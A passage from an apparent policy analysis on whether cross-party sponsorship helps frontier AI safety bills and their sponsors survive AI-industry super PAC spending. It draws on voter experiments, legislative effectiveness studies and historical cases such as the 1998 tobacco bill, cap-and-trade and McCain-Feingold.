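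Such ads may well help a Republican keep a seat. They do little for a frontier AI bill, because voters who see them learn nothing about safety plans or incident reports and have no reason to ask for them. A cosponsor from the other party can bring the bill votes in a closely divided legislature. Supportive spending looks like better protection for a Republican's seat than such a cosponsor, though the results so far hardly prove it. Maloy won with nearly $1 million of support, but Fiefia won without any known help from an AI super PAC, and Bores lost with far more help than either.

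### Is it easier to stop the bill than the sponsor?

Prediction 4 was that groups will press a committee chair, a party leader or a governor to stop a bill when they find its sponsors too expensive to attack. The Utah case supports half of this. Fiefia's bill, HB 286, was clearly much easier to defeat than Fiefia. A one-sentence memo and some phone calls were enough to stall it, while Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores and may not have changed the result.

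There is no support for the other half of the claim, that pressure moves from the sponsor's seat to the bill. In Utah the pressure on the bill came first. Leading the Future endorsed McCay in April, ten weeks after the White House memo and after the legislative session had ended. The pressure on the bill also came from the administration, not a super PAC. The administration and Leading the Future wanted the same policy, but there is no evidence that Leading the Future asked for the memo, and the White House had warned donors against the network only a few months earlier. The president could have opposed a bill from his own party without first considering an election attack on its sponsor.

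The network's support for people who control legislatures is a better sign of what it was doing. Its April endorsements included the speakers of the Florida and Michigan houses, Daniel Perez and Matt Hall. It also spent $800,000 to support the president of the Kansas Senate, Ty Masterson, who won the Republican primary for governor. Leaders like these can often keep a bill from reaching a vote, so winning their goodwill may help the industry more than defeating any one sponsor. But interest groups of every kind support legislative leaders, and the endorsement of Perez is not evidence that he stopped DeSantis's bill to help the industry.

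The Republicans who gave in to pressure are harder to count. Axios reported in February that Republican-led states across the country were working on AI transparency bills. A lawmaker who dropped such a bill after one call from Washington would probably have said nothing about it. Fiefia was willing to refuse and popular enough to win a primary easily. His success may be a poor guide to how a more cautious Republican with less support among voters would do.

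As a senator, Fiefia can reintroduce HB 286 in 2027, but Congress could void much of it. The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, covers what Broadband Breakfast called the core of the bill. The act would leave states free to protect minors, so Fiefia could probably keep the child protection plans. In June, he and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter opposing a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws.

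## Do voters reward or punish lawmakers who work across parties?

Most American voters approve of politicians who work with the other party. But each party's strongest supporters approve less of their own representatives for doing so, and these voters have the most influence in the primaries that decide safe seats. A cosponsor from the other party could therefore give an attacker something to use against the sponsor. Experiments on voters suggest that this risk is fairly small, and that primary voters care a great deal about whether they agree with the sponsor's policies.

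### Strong partisans and everyone else

*Electoral Incentives and Partisan Conflict in Congress* (Harbridge and Malhotra, 2011) reports two experiments from a national online survey of 1,000 people in October 2008. In the first, some people read that about 30% of the bills introduced in a recent House session had support from both parties. Others read that about 80% of the bills that became law had such support. Both statements were true. Of those who read the lower figure, 55% had little or no confidence in Congress, compared with 46% of those who read the higher one. Strong Democrats and Republicans reacted much like everyone else.

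In the second experiment, each participant judged one member of Congress. Democrats read about Bud Cramer, an Alabama Democrat, and Republicans read about Steve LaTourette, an Ohio Republican. Independents read about one or the other. Both men's voting records had changed sharply between 2006 and 2007, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that the member almost always voted with his party on key issues and others that he split his votes about evenly.

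The evenly split record raised approval, measured from 0 to 100, by about 11 points among independents and 12 among people weakly attached to the member's party, but lowered it by 7.5 points among strong partisans. The difference across the whole sample was not statistically significant.

In a primary open only to party members, the net effect depends on the share of voters who are strong partisans. If that share is s, these results imply an average change in approval of 11.6(1 − s) − 7.5s, which is zero when s is about 0.61. A bipartisan record would raise the member's approval by 2 points if half the voters were strong partisans and lower it by nearly 2 if 70% were. In the earlier worked example, goodwill from voters had to cut an attack's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.35 to deter it, and a change in approval as small as 2 points would rarely do that.

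Cosponsoring one bill is also a much milder act than voting with the other party on about half of the issues that an ideological group considered important, which is what people in the experiment learned the member had done. They could therefore judge his positions as well as his willingness to cooperate. A strong Democrat who disapproved of Cramer may have been objecting to his conservative votes, and would have less to object to in an AI bill that Democrats liked.

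Republican voters may be less receptive than Democrats to lawmakers who work across parties. In a 2014 Pew survey, 64% of Democrats but only 49% of Republicans said they liked elected officials who make compromises, according to Tufts Now's *Why do Republican voters disapprove of compromise more than Democrats?* (2018). But Harbridge and Malhotra found that Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly when they judged an actual member of Congress.

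Members of Congress behave as though voters in safe seats want partisans. Harbridge and Malhotra counted a bill as bipartisan if at least a fifth of its cosponsors came from outside the sponsor's party. In 2005 and 2006, Jim Costa, a Democrat, represented an evenly divided district around Fresno, California, and 59% of the bills he cosponsored were bipartisan. The figure was 24% for Barbara Lee, whose district around Oakland was 87% Democratic. Members can also change as their districts do. As the Republican share of the presidential vote in Steve Chabot's Ohio district fell from 57% to 47%, his share of bipartisan cosponsorships rose from 41% to 55%.

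### Is the fear of primary voters justified?

Lawmakers sometimes vote against a bill that would give them part of what they want. For example, a legislator who wants to raise a tobacco tax from $1 to $2 might reject an increase to $1.50. Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong call such an offer a half-loaf compromise in their 2020 book *Rejecting Compromise*. When they asked 257 state legislators about a gas tax halfway between the current rate and the one each legislator preferred, 23% said they would vote no (Institute for Policy Research, *Why Do Legislators Reject 'Half-Loaf' Compromises?*).

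Fear of voters explains part of this. *Legislators Reject Half-Loaf Compromises Because They Fear Voter Retribution* (2020), a chapter of the book, reports that state legislators who thought voters were very likely to punish a compromise were 21 percent less likely to vote for it. The next chapter, *Primary Voters as the Source of Punishment* (2020), finds that legislators mostly feared primary voters, rather than general election voters or donors. In Congress between 2011 and 2015, Republicans whose districts had more supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement hostile to compromise, were more likely to vote against compromise bills.

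Legislators' fear that voters will punish them for compromising is partly justified. In experiments on a representative sample of the public, most voters, including most primary voters, rewarded legislators for compromising. But primary voters in the legislator's own party who opposed the particular compromise disapproved of the legislator and voted against them. These voters made up about a third of a legislator's primary voters.

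*Voter Punishment Is Rare but Real* (2020), the chapter on these experiments, explains why a legislator might worry about a third of the voters even though they can't defeat anybody alone. These voters can rally behind a strong challenger, or persuade less informed voters that the compromise was a betrayal. A super PAC could help with both, since it can pay for the challenger's advertising and reach voters who have never heard of the bill.

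The third group consists of people who dislike a particular deal, so its members vary with the deal. On an AI bill, it might include both voters who want more regulation and voters who want less. For example, a Democratic primary voter who favors strict AI rules could punish a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act because the bill preempts state laws.

Cross-party sponsorship is also unusually public because a cosponsor's name stays on the bill. A lawmaker who makes a private deal, by contrast, can vote for the result along with many others. Anderson and colleagues asked state legislators to imagine a negotiation, and those who imagined a private meeting were more willing to compromise than those who imagined a public one.

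### How much does the policy itself matter?

In a later experiment, *The Electoral Challenge of Balancing Primary and General Electorates*, Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong (2023) measured how voters respond to a lawmaker's positions. In July 2021, they asked more than 13,000 people for their views on twelve issues, then described an invented senator seeking reelection who either agreed or disagreed with the respondent on three of them.

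Agreement raised the senator's margin over the challenger by 89 percentage points in a primary and by 53 points in a general election. In the primary, it raised the senator's share of the vote from less than 30% to more than 70%. Party labels probably explain part of the difference between the two elections, since they help voters choose in a general election but not in a primary, where both candidates have the same label. The researchers expect smaller effects in real elections, where voters hear about much more than three prominent issues.

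They combine the effect of agreement with the division of opinion among voters. Supporting a measure instead of opposing it changes a lawmaker's margin by

a × (y − n)

where a is the effect of agreement, y is the share of voters who favor the measure and n is the share who oppose it. Suppose that a is 0.2 for a single AI bill, a number invented for illustration. If 65% of primary voters favor the bill and 35% oppose it, sponsoring it gains the lawmaker 0.2 × 0.30, or 6 points. If the shares are reversed, it costs 6 points.

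This suggests why attacking a popular bill is risky. An attack ad may turn some voters against the bill, which lowers y, but it also makes more people think about the issue when they vote, which raises a. If most of them still favor the bill, the ad helps the bill's sponsor. If the attacks on Bores backfired, this may be why.

A lawmaker with a popular bill may not have to choose between primary and general election voters. Anderson and colleagues used a 2016 survey to compare the two groups' opinions on 21 issues for each senator, and found that majorities of both groups took the same side in 72% of cases. When the majorities disagreed, primary voters were usually more united, which gave the senator more reason to side with them.

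### Popular rules and ads about other things

The industry's ads suggest that it did not expect primary voters in either party to share its views on AI. Before the May 2026 runoffs in Texas, The Texas Tribune reported that most ads by AI super PACs did not explicitly mention AI, while polls found most voters skeptical of the technology and opposed to data centers in their communities. The ads for Democrats in Illinois had been similar.

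Opinion among all voters does not prove that primary voters in both parties want frontier AI rules. People can dislike data centers without caring about safety plans, and some of the Utah Republicans who voted out their Senate president may have felt this way. Super PACs may also avoid mentioning AI because voters care more about other subjects. But a super PAC that thought its position on AI would win votes would have had good reason to advertise it, and these groups rarely did so in either party's primaries.

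Agreement between the parties' voters protects a sponsor only when the attack is about AI. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent about $372,000 airing an ad that called Chris Gober, a House candidate in Texas, a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The closest the ad came to AI was mentioning his support for technology investment to "defeat China". The group paid for nearly half of the advertising for Gober, and he won the nomination. Another of its ads promised that Jessica Steinmann would promote American innovation, back law enforcement and make life more affordable.

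None of this shows that Gober or Steinmann was running against a sponsor of AI rules, but the same kind of ad could defeat one. A voter who wanted AI rules would learn from the ad that one candidate was loyal to Trump but would learn nothing about the other candidate's bill, so the bill's popularity would not help its sponsor.

A cosponsor from the other party can make such an attack easier. An ad could tell Democratic primary voters that their representative had worked with one of Trump's allies, without saying what the two had worked on. The sponsor can answer by presenting the partnership as a way to get things done. *The Partisanship of Bipartisanship* (Westwood, 2021) suggests that what politicians say about cooperation matters more than what they do, partly because constituents know so little about their positions. This lack of knowledge also helps the attacker. *Partisan Appeals to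 Bipartisanship* (2024) argues that when lawmakers advertise a bill as bipartisan, the other side has reason to offer the public a different account of it.

In the 2026 primaries, people on both sides of the AI debate appealed to party loyalty. After losing in Manhattan, Bores described his opponents as "the very people funding Donald Trump", according to WYSU. Public First quoted Trump in support of Celeste Maloy. Mentioning a partner in the other party would have added little to either appeal.

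These habits make sense in safe seats, where strong partisans make up a larger share of the people who choose the winner. A sponsor there would do better to campaign on the policy without mentioning the partner from the other party. The partner is more useful in a competitive general election, because independents and weak partisans like cooperation. The AI networks mostly avoided such elections, so they were most likely to attack the sponsors whom a partner could help least with voters.

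### Do cross-party cosponsors help bills become law?

Lawmakers who attract more support from the other party tend to have more success in Congress, whatever the effect on voters. Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2022), in *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking*, studied every member of the House and Senate from 1973 to 2016. They compared the average share of cosponsors from the other party on each member's bills, leaving out bills with no cosponsors, with a score for how far the member's bills advanced toward becoming law. The average score was 1.0. The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Obernolte, a Republican, began with a 60% share, as three of its five original cosponsors were Democrats.

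A typical increase in this share (one standard deviation, or about 19 percentage points) went with a rise in the score of 0.08 in the House and 0.06 in the Senate. The benefit shrank as the share grew. In the House, a member whose share was p gained an estimated

1.828p − 1.844p²

which peaks at about one half. Going from 10% to 30% adds about 0.22 to the score, while going from 30% to 50% adds only 0.07. Beyond that point the score falls, presumably because the sponsor is losing support at home in their own party.

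This correlation does not show that cosponsors from the other party help lawmakers pass bills. Moderates may find it easier both to attract those cosponsors and to pass bills. *Bipartisan Political Brands* (Clarke and Byrnes, 2026) found that members of the Problem Solvers Caucus, a bipartisan House group, were more effective lawmakers but also more centrist. Bills that are already advancing may also attract cosponsors who want to share the credit.

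Harbridge-Yong and colleagues compare each member with the same member in other years, which removes the influence of lasting traits such as skill or temperament. They also adjust for ideology, seniority, party control and committee posts. Successful bills gather more cosponsors of every kind, so to reduce that effect they use the share of cosponsors from the other party instead of the number. The relationship also holds when they count only important laws.

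These steps can't rule out the possibility that a member chose easier bills in one session than in another. An easy bill would attract cosponsors from both parties and pass, so the cosponsors would seem to have helped. The study also compares lawmakers' whole records rather than individual bills, so it can't show how much a Republican cosponsor would improve the chances of a Democrat's AI bill, particularly one that a wealthy industry opposes.

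State legislatures show a similar but less consistent pattern. In *The Bipartisan Path Revisited*, Dobson (2025) examined 401,720 bills in 43 states from 2009 to 2018. Raising the share of a lawmaker's cosponsors who come from the other party from zero to 100 percent was associated with a gain of 0.164 in effectiveness. A more realistic increase of 20 percentage points corresponds to a gain of about 0.03, slightly less than the gain associated with one extra term in office. Dobson found some evidence that the benefit shrinks where the majority is very secure, as it is in Utah. In the podcast *Can we make legislators more effective?*, Grossmann (2026) summarized Dobson's view that finding partners in the other party "may not work everywhere".

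Passing bills could also protect a lawmaker's seat a little. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues cite research that found effective lawmakers face weaker competition in primaries, but also evidence that members who often vote against their party face stronger competition. It is unknown which effect is larger for the sponsor of an AI bill.

The case for bipartisan sponsorship is stronger as a way to pass a bill than as protection in elections. The Senate needs 60 votes to pass most legislation, so a federal AI law will almost certainly need support from both parties, as WYSU noted. But a lawmaker's position in Congress matters far more than the party mix of the cosponsors. In the House, becoming a committee chair was associated with a gain of 2.77 in a lawmaker's effectiveness score, about 33 times the gain associated with a typical increase in cross-party support.

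## Have earlier cross-party bills survived when one party's donors turned against them?

On April 1, 1998, the Senate Commerce Committee voted 19 to 1 for a bill to regulate tobacco. Eleven weeks later the full Senate killed it, with help from at least seven of the 19 senators who had supported it in committee.

An opponent can break a cross-party coalition by getting a sponsor to withdraw, other members of the sponsor's party to stop supporting the bill, or leaders to refuse to hold a vote.

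This section covers bills in Congress since 1995 that members of both parties sponsored or voted for in committee, that interests close to one party organized against, and whose fate is settled. Many bills would qualify, and the ones chosen here span four subjects and deliberately include one that became law. Famous defeats are still easier to find than quiet successes, so these cases can show how coalitions break but not how often.

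### The tobacco industry leaves its own deal

The tobacco bill grew out of a June 1997 agreement between cigarette companies and state attorneys general to settle the states' lawsuits. The companies would pay up to $368 billion over 25 years and accept limits on advertising in return for some protection from future lawsuits. The agreement could take effect only if Congress passed a law.

Republican leaders gave the job of writing the tobacco bill to John McCain of Arizona, who chaired the Commerce Committee. His committee raised the payments to $516 billion, 40% more than the companies had agreed to in the settlement, and roughly doubled the penalties for failing to reduce teenage smoking, according to the committee's *National Tobacco Policy and Youth Smoking Reduction Act* (1998). The heads of five tobacco companies had praised the settlement at a hearing in February, but the industry pulled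 out after the committee's changes.

The tobacco industry then spent about $40 million on advertising against McCain's bill, nearly three times the $14 million that health insurers had spent on their "Harry and Louise" ads in 1994. Public health groups ran ads too, but the industry's campaign overwhelmed them, according to CancerNetwork's *Senate Fails to Bring McCain Tobacco Control Bill to a Vote*. McCain put the industry's spending at $100 million in the Congressional Record (1998), but he added "so I am told", and most accounts use the lower figure.

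### How a health bill became a tax bill

The ads attacked the bill as a tax increase and an expansion of government, with little in defense of smoking. Republican senators made the same case against the bill on the floor. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky said it was about "tax and spend" and that 60% of the new taxes would fall on people earning less than $30,000 a year.

The label had some basis. The bill would have raised the price of cigarettes by an estimated $1.10 a pack over five years, according to the Congressional Research Service, and John Ashcroft of Missouri pointed out that it required companies to pass the cost on to smokers. But in the final day's debate, printed in the Congressional Record (1998), opponents put the total cost at between $600 billion and $998 billion, above the committee's $516 billion. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, replied that it was a tax nobody had to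 pay "unless you buy a pack of cigarettes."

A *Wall Street Journal*/NBC poll after the vote found that 56% of respondents thought the Senate should have passed the bill and 39% disagreed. But 52% also said that a lawmaker's vote on tobacco would make little difference to how they voted in the fall. On June 9, conservatives had given Republican senators a different poll, partly paid for by tobacco companies and worded against the bill, in which voters opposed it by 57% to 34%.

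McConnell, who ran the Republicans' Senate campaign committee, advised Majority Leader Trent Lott that he could safely drop the bill. On the day of the vote, he told a closed meeting of Republican senators that the industry would run television ads supporting those who voted to kill it. The National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids (1998) filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission, calling this an illegal campaign contribution. The complaint was based on press reports, and an industry spokesman said the companies had not yet decided whether to help particular candidates.

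The industry reportedly promised support, which carries little risk of retaliation. Without having to threaten any Republican, it could reassure members already inclined to leave that somebody would pay to defend them.

### Where the tobacco coalition broke

On June 17, the Senate voted 57 to 42 to end debate, three votes short of the 60 it needed. Fourteen Republicans voted to go ahead, and Wendell Ford of Kentucky and Charles Robb of Virginia, both from tobacco states, were the only Democrats who did not. A second vote, to waive a budget rule that the bill broke, got 53 votes and also needed 60, so the bill went back to committee. (The press summary in California Healthline's *TOBACCO* describes that vote as 53 to 46 to set the waiver aside, but the Standard-Times' *Senate Kills Tobacco Bill After Fierce Debate* (1998) reported that the bill's supporters were the ones who fell seven short.)

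Eight of the committee's 20 members, seven Republicans and Ford, voted against ending debate in the roll call. Since only one member had opposed the bill in April, at least six of those Republicans had supported it before voting to block it in June. If any three of them had voted to end debate, the Senate would have moved to a final vote.

One of them, Ted Stevens of Alaska, raised the budget objection. He said he had voted for the bill in committee expecting the Senate to improve it later, but it had become too complex and expensive. Seven of the 16 senators who signed the motion to end debate, including Stevens and Lott, later voted against it. Signing such a motion can be a formality, but the reversal suggests that a signature shouldn't be treated as a commitment of support.

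By then, senators had removed the limits on companies' liability, which Robb thought were necessary to get the industry to accept advertising restrictions. They had also added a tax cut for married couples and money to fight illegal drugs. Democrats complained that Republicans had insisted on both additions, then said the bill had too much in it to pass. Pete Domenici, the Republican chairman of the Budget Committee, answered that the bill had broken the budget rules before anybody amended it.

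It is hard to know how many votes the industry's money changed. Senators who voted with the industry had received an average of nearly $26,000 from it, several times as much as those who voted against it. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Strong Link Shown Between Senate…* found the same pattern over a longer period. But companies give to politicians who already agree with them, so the pattern would exist even if the money had changed no votes.

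McCain supported the bill to the end. He made a last appeal to his Republican colleagues on the morning of the vote, and *Time* reported that Lott told him, "We're pulling it down, John." The bill failed without visible harm to McCain's seat, and he won reelection that November with 69% of the vote.

### Climate bills lose their sponsors

McCain was also the lead Republican on the first major Senate bill to limit greenhouse gases, which he wrote with Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat. It would have set a national cap on emissions and let companies trade permits. The Senate rejected it by 55 to 43 in October 2003 and rejected a later version by 60 to 38 in June 2005. Six Republicans voted in favor each time.

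This coalition was small from the start, and it failed several years before conservative groups made climate a test of party loyalty. Some Democrats from states that produced coal, oil or cars also voted against the bill. Donors cannot fully explain what came later, because the bill never had majority support.

Republican support did not disappear at once. In June 2008, a similar bill by Lieberman and John Warner, a Virginia Republican, got 48 votes to end debate, seven of them from Republicans, with 16 senators absent. Its supporters said six of the absent senators would have voted with them, for a total of 54. McCain, who was running for president that year, promised a cap on emissions.

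Also in 2008, Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group founded by the Koch brothers, began asking politicians to sign a "No Climate Tax" pledge. The brothers owned Koch Industries, a large oil and chemicals company. Signers promised to oppose any climate legislation that included "a net increase in government revenue", according to a press release from the group.

The pledge spread quickly among new Republicans. Grist reported that 76 of the 85 who entered the House after the 2010 election had signed it as candidates, and that 57 of those 76 had received money from Koch Industries' political committee. More than 530 officials at all levels had signed by the time the new Congress was due to meet, according to Inside Climate News' *Tax Pledge Adds Another Political Hurdle to U.S. Climate Action*. By July 2013 the signers included 25 senators and 144 House members, according to Facing South's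 *NC lawmakers embrace Koch-backed pledge against climate action* (2013).

A pledge helps a group hold a party together for very little money. A group that relies on attack ads has to find and fight each lawmaker who strays, but once a lawmaker has signed a pledge, any future primary opponent can accuse them of breaking it. Americans for Prosperity also openly warned that Republicans who backed a carbon tax would "be at a severe disadvantage in the Republican nomination process", according to the Office of Senator Whitehouse, a Democrat who campaigns against the group's influence.

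The coalition finally broke up as it lost sponsors. Warner retired. McCain opposed the bill that passed the House 219 to 212 in June 2009 with eight Republican votes, and he did not join the Senate effort that followed. In 2010 he also faced a primary challenger from the right. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina took McCain's place as the Republican partner and worked with Kerry and Lieberman for about six months. Republicans in Charleston County censured him, partly for this work.

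Graham withdrew on April 24, 2010, two days before the three senators planned to present their bill. He blamed Democratic leaders for deciding to take up immigration first. In July, Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, gave up on a vote because he lacked 60 votes and could not find a Republican supporter. Media Matters later called this period the last serious push for national carbon pricing.

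Another possible explanation is the recession. Unemployment was close to 10%, and many lawmakers in both parties did not want to raise the price of energy. But a weak economy explains caution about one bill better than it explains why so many new Republicans promised in advance to oppose every bill of that kind.

### Bob Inglis and Jeff Flake

Republicans best remember the case of Bob Inglis, a conservative congressman from South Carolina. Inglis voted against the House cap-and-trade bill in 2009. He instead proposed a bill to tax carbon and cut payroll taxes by the same amount, cosponsored by Republican Jeff Flake of Arizona and Democrat Dan Lipinski of Illinois. On June 22, 2010, Inglis lost a Republican runoff to Trey Gowdy, a local prosecutor, by about 71% to 29%.

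The pledge's wording allowed Inglis's bill, which would have raised no extra revenue, but this did not help him. Primary voters were unlikely to study the difference between a tax and a tax swap, and having a Democratic cosponsor did not protect him among people who disliked the idea itself.

Inglis has said his position on climate hurt him most. But he had also voted for the 2008 bank bailout, opposed sending more troops to Iraq in 2007, and voted to rebuke Joe Wilson, a fellow South Carolina Republican who had shouted "You lie!" at President Obama. Many incumbents who had supported the bailout were in trouble that year.

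Flake cosponsored the same carbon tax bill, kept his House seat in 2010 and won a Senate seat in 2012. He had opposed the bailout and was known mainly for fighting federal spending, so his voters had less reason to doubt him than Inglis's did. As with Bores and Lasher in New York, the lead sponsor lost and the cosponsor did not, though other differences could explain the outcome in either case. Inglis's defeat may still have frightened other Republicans if they believed his position on climate had caused it, whether or not it had.

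### The antitrust bill that never got a vote

Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the American Innovation and Choice Online Act in October 2021. It would have stopped the largest technology platforms from favoring their own products over competitors'. Amazon, for example, could not have used its search results to push its own brands ahead of others. Six senators from each party sponsored the bill, and the Judiciary Committee approved it by 16 to 6 in January 2022, with votes from all 11 Democrats and five Republicans.

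The technology companies and groups they funded spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising against the bill. The companies' employees gave mostly to Democrats, but the companies themselves lobbied both parties and funded groups that appealed to each. This makes the case a less clear example of one party's donors turning against a bill than tobacco, where the industry's money went mainly to Republicans.

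The sponsors did not withdraw, and they said they had the 60 votes they needed. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, doubted it and never scheduled a vote. He may have been right, since four Democratic senators had asked Klobuchar to change the bill because they feared it would make harmful posts harder for platforms to remove, and several senators who had approved it in committee said it needed more work. Without a vote, it is unclear which of them would have opposed it.

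When a leader holds back a bill, senators who want both the industry's donations and a reputation for standing up to it can keep both, because they never have to vote. Technology companies had much less to lose from two smaller antitrust measures that Congress did pass in December 2022 as part of a large spending bill. One raised the fees for big mergers, and the other helped state attorneys general keep their cases in the courts they had chosen.

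Neither lead sponsor lost a seat over the bill. Grassley won reelection in 2022 and Klobuchar in 2024. But Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican who had worked with Democrats on the House version, missed out on a chairmanship over it. He was the senior Republican on the House antitrust subcommittee, but when his party took control in 2023, it chose Thomas Massie, who opposed such bills, as chairman.

### Why campaign finance reform passed

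McCain and Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat, first introduced their campaign finance bill in 1995. It aimed to ban "soft money", the unlimited donations that companies, unions and rich people gave to political parties. The parties raised about $500 million this way in the 2000 elections. Most Republican leaders opposed the ban, as did the National Rifle Association and anti-abortion groups, which objected to the bill's limits on advertising before elections.

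For years the bill failed the same way the tobacco bill had. In September 1998, all 45 Democrats and seven Republicans voted to end debate, eight votes short of the 60 needed. By March 2002 the Senate had 50 Democrats, and it passed the bill 60 to 40, with 11 Republicans in favor. President George W. Bush signed it a week later despite doubts about parts of it.

The campaign finance law did not need unusually broad Republican support. Only 22% of Republican senators voted for it, whereas 26% of those who voted on the 1998 tobacco bill supported that bill. The tobacco bill still lost because Democrats held five fewer seats than they did when the campaign finance law passed. Election gains therefore helped campaign finance reform at least as much as persuading opponents did.

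Republican leaders in the House also tried to stop the bill. In July 2001 they proposed debate rules that supporters thought would ruin the bill. The House rejected the rules, and the leaders set the bill aside. Supporters then used a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 members, a majority of the House, sign it. About 20 Republicans joined nearly all the Democrats, and the petition reached 218 signatures in January 2002. The House passed the bill by 240 to 189 on February 14, with 41 Republicans in favor.

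McCain's 2000 presidential campaign, which made the issue famous, helped the bill, as did the collapse in December 2001 of Enron, an energy company and large political donor. The sponsors also agreed to raise the limit on individual donations to a candidate from $1,000 to $2,000, a concession that many politicians liked. Some donors wanted the ban, including a group of business executives who supported it partly because they were tired of being asked for money.

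The sponsors were still punished. Republican groups spent heavily to defeat Feingold in 1998 despite his partnership with McCain, and he won by only about two percentage points. The worked example would lead us to expect this spending against a sponsor whose seat the other party hopes to win. Christopher Shays, the Republican leader of the House bill, was next in line to chair a major committee in 2003, but party leaders chose a less senior member. Many people in Congress saw this as punishment for the petition.

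Only part of the law survived. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down its limits on election advertising by companies and unions, which led to the creation of super PACs.

### Tobacco rules return with a company's support

Supporters of tobacco regulation eventually succeeded too, after Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, changed sides. In 2004, Republicans and Democrats in both houses sponsored a narrower bill to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. The Congressional Research Service (2004) described it as the product of months of negotiations between public health groups and Philip Morris, both of which supported it. The Senate passed it by voice vote that October, but it did not become law.

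Congress passed a similar law in June 2009, by 79 to 17 in the Senate and 307 to 97 in the House. Democrats then controlled both houses and the presidency, so the company's support was not the only difference. But such lopsided votes would have been hard to get if the industry had been united against the bill.

*Compromise or Capitulation?* warns about the concessions made in such deals. In 1965, Congress required warning labels on cigarettes but also barred states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising. Cigarette companies later used the labels in court to argue that smokers had known the risk. A coalition can hold because its members have given the industry something it values more than what the bill takes away.

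### Which breaks can a partner prevent?

The table lists the main cases by where the coalition broke and keeps the sponsors' seats separate from the bills.

| Bill | High point of cross-party support | Where the coalition broke | Fate of the bill | Fate of sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, 1998 | Committee, 19–1 | Other Republicans left, then their leader ended the debate | Died three votes short of 60 | McCain reelected in 1998 |
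| Climate, 2003–2010 | Seven Republicans in the 2008 Senate vote | Republican sponsors withdrew and nobody replaced them | No Senate vote in 2010 | McCain and Graham kept their seats; Inglis, who led a separate carbon tax bill, lost |
| Technology antitrust, 2022 | Committee, 16–6 | The Democratic leader scheduled no vote | Never reached the floor | Grassley and Klobuchar reelected; Buck passed over as chairman |
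| Campaign finance, 2002 | House, 240–189 | House leaders set it aside, and a petition forced a vote | Became law | Feingold narrowly reelected in 1998; Shays passed over as chairman |

A cross-party partner does little to stop a sponsor from withdrawing. Graham's Democratic partners could not protect him from Republicans at home, and once he left, only Democrats and Lieberman, by then an independent, supported the bill. A second Republican leader would have helped them more than a more enthusiastic Democrat. When a bill depends on one member of a party, it loses that party's support if the member withdraws, and opponents can easily see whom to press.

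Sponsorship may do more to keep other members from leaving. The Republicans who abandoned the tobacco bill in 1998 had voted for it in committee, and Stevens could present that as a vote to let the process continue. None of the lead sponsors of the antitrust or campaign finance bills abandoned them. Lawmakers have a harder time explaining their opposition to a bill they wrote than to one they let through a committee. This is a reason to recruit sponsors early and to treat lopsided committee votes with caution, including the 8 to 0 vote for Utah's AI bill. But McCain's retreat on climate shows that even a lead sponsor can leave when the party moves far enough.

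When a leader refuses to hold a vote, cross-party sponsorship helps more in the House than in the Senate. A House discharge petition can force a vote, but it needs 218 signatures, so the minority party must find members of the majority who will defy their own leaders. A sponsor from the majority can recruit them and give them political cover, as Shays did. The Senate has no equally practical way around its majority leader. Sponsors there can threaten to attach their bill to other legislation, which helped McCain get two weeks of debate on campaign finance in 2001, but Klobuchar and Grassley never got a vote on their bill.

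## Is the cross-party coalition on AI holding?

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from the Republicans' budget bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, had championed the ban. Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a shorter ban with him, then abandoned that deal and led the amendment to remove the ban. By the time of the vote the ban was clearly going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

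The tally therefore overstates how many senators had firm objections to preemption. Republicans held 53 seats, so the 47 Democrats needed only four Republican votes to win. Nobody knows how many of the other 48 Republicans who voted with them would have done so if their votes had decided the result.

Republican leaders and the White House tried to revive the ban in November by attaching it to the annual defense bill. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) described Republicans as openly split. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican and until recently a close ally of the president, wrote that states "must retain the right to regulate" AI. Congress left the ban out of the bill.

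President Trump then acted alone, ordering the Justice Department on December 11, 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he told the White House science office to recommend a federal law overriding state laws that conflicted with his policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he still needed judges or Congress to do it.

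### Why is it easier to block a ban than to write a law?

The opponents of preemption had different reasons. Greene was defending states' rights. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, told Weigel that the AI industry "controls this White House". Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, complained that the president's main adviser on AI represented big technology companies rather than Trump's voters. They could all support removing the ban because doing so left each state free to do as it liked.

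A federal law needs a majority for one text, and that text has to settle questions on which the coalition's members disagree, including who tests the models, who decides whether to stop a release, and which state laws survive. Suppose that 80% of the 99 senators would accept the bill's answer to each of these three questions, and that their views on each question are independent of their views on the others. Then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, would accept all three answers. That is about 51 senators, nine short of the 60 needed to end debate. A coalition can shrink this much without anybody changing their mind, although the 80% is invented and real senators trade a loss on one question for a win on another.

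Advocacy groups have found it easier to agree on AI rules than lawmakers have. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders whose signers ranged from Public Citizen and Common Cause on the left to the Institute for Family Studies on the right. The signers asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal "floor" that states could build on. But the groups did not have to write the standards, or win over a senator who would support standards only if the states lost their powers.

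### What Obernolte and Trahan gave each other

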